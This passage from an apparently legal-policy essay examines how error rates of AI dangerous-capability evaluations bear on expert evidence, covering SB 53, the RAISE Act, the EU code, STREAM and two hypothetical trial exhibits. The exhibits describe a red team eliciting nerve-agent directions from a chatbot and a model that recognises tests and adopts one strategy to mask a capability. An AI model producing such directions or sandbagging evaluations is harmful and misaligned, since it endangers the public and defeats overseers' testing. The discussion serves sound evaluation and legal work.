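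Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when a condition fails. An error rate could likewise be stated for, for example, a named model version with named tools and safeguards, and lapse if any of those changed or if the cost of computing fell by half.

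Parts of the error rate can still apply when the model changes. A program that checks for a secret string works the same way whichever model found the string, and the uncertainty from having only 50 tasks follows from arithmetic. The grader's error rates have to be measured again with new labels, which two specialists might produce in a week. Elicitation needs the most work, since the old result is little evidence of what the new model can do with better tools.

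Whether an error rate has to cover later models depends on what the plaintiff wants. In a claim for damages over a chatbot that somebody used in 2026, the expert needs error rates only for that version, and they stay valid when newer models come out. Florida and the San Francisco plaintiffs also want orders restricting future development, so their experts would have to extend an error rate to models that nobody has built yet, which is the weakest use of it. A court could partly avoid this problem by ordering new tests of each model instead of relying on a forecast.

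### What developers have to disclose

An expert can calculate error rates from another party's evaluation only if the report gives the sample sizes, the number of runs and the grader's record. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers must publish a report before deploying a frontier model, summarizing their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The law does not require a confidence interval or an error rate. Its ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company would probably not break the law just by publishing a score without an interval.

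New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to KPMG, which adds that Illinois has passed a similar law with annual independent audits of compliance. Gluck (2026) points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the governor's amendments brought the New York act closer to California's. The New York act does not require uncertainty figures either. The federal government has opposed state laws of this kind, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so they may not last in their present form.

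Any of these laws could still help a litigant indirectly. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, in which companies disclose information and government verifies it. They say California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models. The state has begun to strengthen them. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Governor Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. One of the new laws, SB 813, creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors.

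If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Relevance is only one requirement for expert evidence, so a plaintiff could presumably still argue that the auditor's methods were unreliable. The criteria for approving auditors are due by 1 May 2027. Whether they require auditors to measure their own error rates may matter more to future trials than anything in SB 53.

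A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter calls for rigorous evaluations and a safety margin for uncertainties, including under-elicitation. A margin is a sensible way to treat an error nobody can measure, but the chapter sets no figure for it and requires no confidence interval. The chapter also promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the word. Charnock and colleagues match the code's three descriptions of appropriate access to their own three access levels, the lowest of which is black-box.

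Other guidance is voluntary. In its work on benchmarks, NIST encourages evaluators to report uncertainty and to say which kind of accuracy an interval covers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) drew up with other governments' AI institutes, recommends reporting uncertainty, limitations and potential sources of error.

The most specific is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the proposed standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. To get any credit for its item on uncertainty, a report must give a measure such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. For full credit, it must also give the number of runs. Under another item, a report should state what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down before testing. The standard covers only the quality of reporting,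 so a report could satisfy every item and still describe a bad test. The standard also doesn't cover red teaming or trials with human participants.

| Law or guidance | Status in early December 2026 | Uncertainty figures |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Not required |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | Not required |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Voluntary route to legal compliance | A safety margin, with no set figure |
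| NIST and ISED guidance | Voluntary | Encouraged |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Voluntary | Needed for credit |

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which predate it. All three companies used some form of the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did not. None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation for any test or specified what would falsify its conclusions. One of Anthropic's private tests had only 33 questions, few enough that a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way from sample size alone.

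They also found that OpenAI's choice of question format could mislead a court. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and it scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When the test's designers later asked both models to pick out every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An expert who relied on the first result might testify that the newer model was no more capable, and a confidence interval would not have revealed the problem. These reports are now more than a year old, so the latest ones may not have the same gaps.

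A more basic problem is that an error rate requires a clear definition of what counts as dangerous, which the companies' own safety policies often lack. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached. An expert cannot calculate how often a company's tests would wrongly trigger such a threshold, or wrongly fail to trigger it.

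### First exhibit: a harmful output that others can reproduce

Suppose a plaintiff's red team tried 9,000 prompts on a chatbot, and one of them produced directions for making a nerve agent. The team then ran that prompt another 200 times and got equivalent directions 14 times. A chemist is ready to testify that the directions would work.

The defence would say that the red team has no known error rate, because nobody has measured how often it reports a harmless output as dangerous. The chemist knew who had hired her, and nobody has made the substance. The jury would also be looking at the one prompt in 9,000 that happened to succeed.

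The plaintiff can answer the last point by showing that the team ran the 200 repeats after choosing the prompt, so the choice could not have inflated the result. The prompt's estimated success rate was 7%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 11%. The person who ran the prompt can testify as an ordinary witness that the chatbot wrote the text, and the plaintiff can confirm this with the developer's server logs. The plaintiff needs an expert only to show that the directions would work.

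The plaintiff can also measure the chemist's error rate by having someone give her a mixture of sound directions and directions with a fatal mistake, without saying which are which. By Kaur's formula, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by one divided by the false alarm rate. If the chemist approves none of 60 faulty sets, her false alarm rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, so the multiplier is at least 20. If she approves none of 300, the rate is below 1% with the same confidence, and the multiplier is at least 100. Both multipliers hold only if other mistakes, such as testing the wrong version, are much rarer.

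If the error-rate argument fails, the defence may argue unfair prejudice instead. Federal judges can exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence, and a transcript about nerve agents is frightening. The plaintiff could offer to have the chemist describe the directions instead of showing them, which would also avoid publishing them.

The transcript and the 200 repeats should be admissible. The expert is most open to challenge when going beyond them. For instance, the 8,999 failed prompts in the team's own log would undercut a claim that the chatbot gives such directions to anyone who asks.

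### Second exhibit: a report that the model lacks a capability

Now the developer offers its own report. Its model made ten attempts to take over each of ten simulated company networks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, and all 100 attempts failed. The developer's expert concludes that the model lacks the ability.

The plaintiff's best argument is that nobody knows how often this method would miss a capability that was there, and more runs of the same kind would not answer that question. The 100 failures put an upper limit of 3% on the success rate only if the attempts were independent. If attempts on the same network tend to go the same way, the developer effectively has ten results, and the limit is 26%. Kaur adds the more damaging possibility that a model that recognises a test may adopt a single strategy for everything that follows. All the tests together can then provide no more information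 than that strategy lets through, and the developer cannot strengthen the result by rescoring the data or combining it differently.

The developer would reply that the error rate is only one factor, and that courts have admitted expert testimony without one. In *Gissantaner*, the Sixth Circuit treated a laboratory's missing figures as a matter for cross-examination. The plaintiff could answer that the court in that case had a good error rate from another study, and that the developer has no comparable figure to offer.

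The developer's strongest evidence would be a measured error rate for the whole evaluation. Suppose its testers had earlier examined 40 control models without knowing which had the capability. They found it in 18 of the 20 models that had it and wrongly reported it in one of the 20 that did not. A report of no capability is then about a tenth as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, so someone who initially put the chance of danger at 50% should lower it to about 10%. With so few controls, the true error rates could be much worse. If the miss rate were 32% and the false alarm rate 25%, the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals, the chance of danger would fall only to about 30%.

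That is real evidence, and much better than 100 failures without controls. The plaintiff would still ask whether the controls were like the model in the case. Small password-locked models would be a poor match for a leading model that might recognise a test.

The standard for admission also affects the two exhibits differently. If a court asks whether the field generally accepts a method, the plaintiff can point out that evaluators widely accept tests as proof of what a model can do, but not of what it can't. Under Rule 702, the developer would have to persuade the judge that its conclusion more likely than not reflects a reliable application of the method. The expert would do better to make a narrower claim in either court.

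| Exhibit | Wording that invites exclusion | Wording that is easier to admit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | "This chatbot tells people how to make nerve agents." | "This version, with its public safeguards on, gave directions that I believe would work in 14 of 200 repeats of one prompt. The team had tried 9,000 prompts to find it." |
| No capability found | "This model cannot take over a company network." | "This version did not take over any of ten simulated networks in 100 attempts, with these tools and this budget. The same testers missed the capability in 2 of 20 models that had it. I have no opinion about attackers with better tools." |

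A judge could also require the narrower wording by admitting the results but forbidding the expert to say that the model "lacks" the ability. Maryland's highest court imposed a similar limit on firearms examiners.

The developer's report would face fewer obstacles if it had found a danger and the plaintiff offered it as evidence, because a company's own statements are usually admissible against it without an expert to vouch for the method. A developer that tests its models thoroughly may therefore have to convince the judge to admit its reassuring results, even though a plaintiff could easily introduce the alarming ones.
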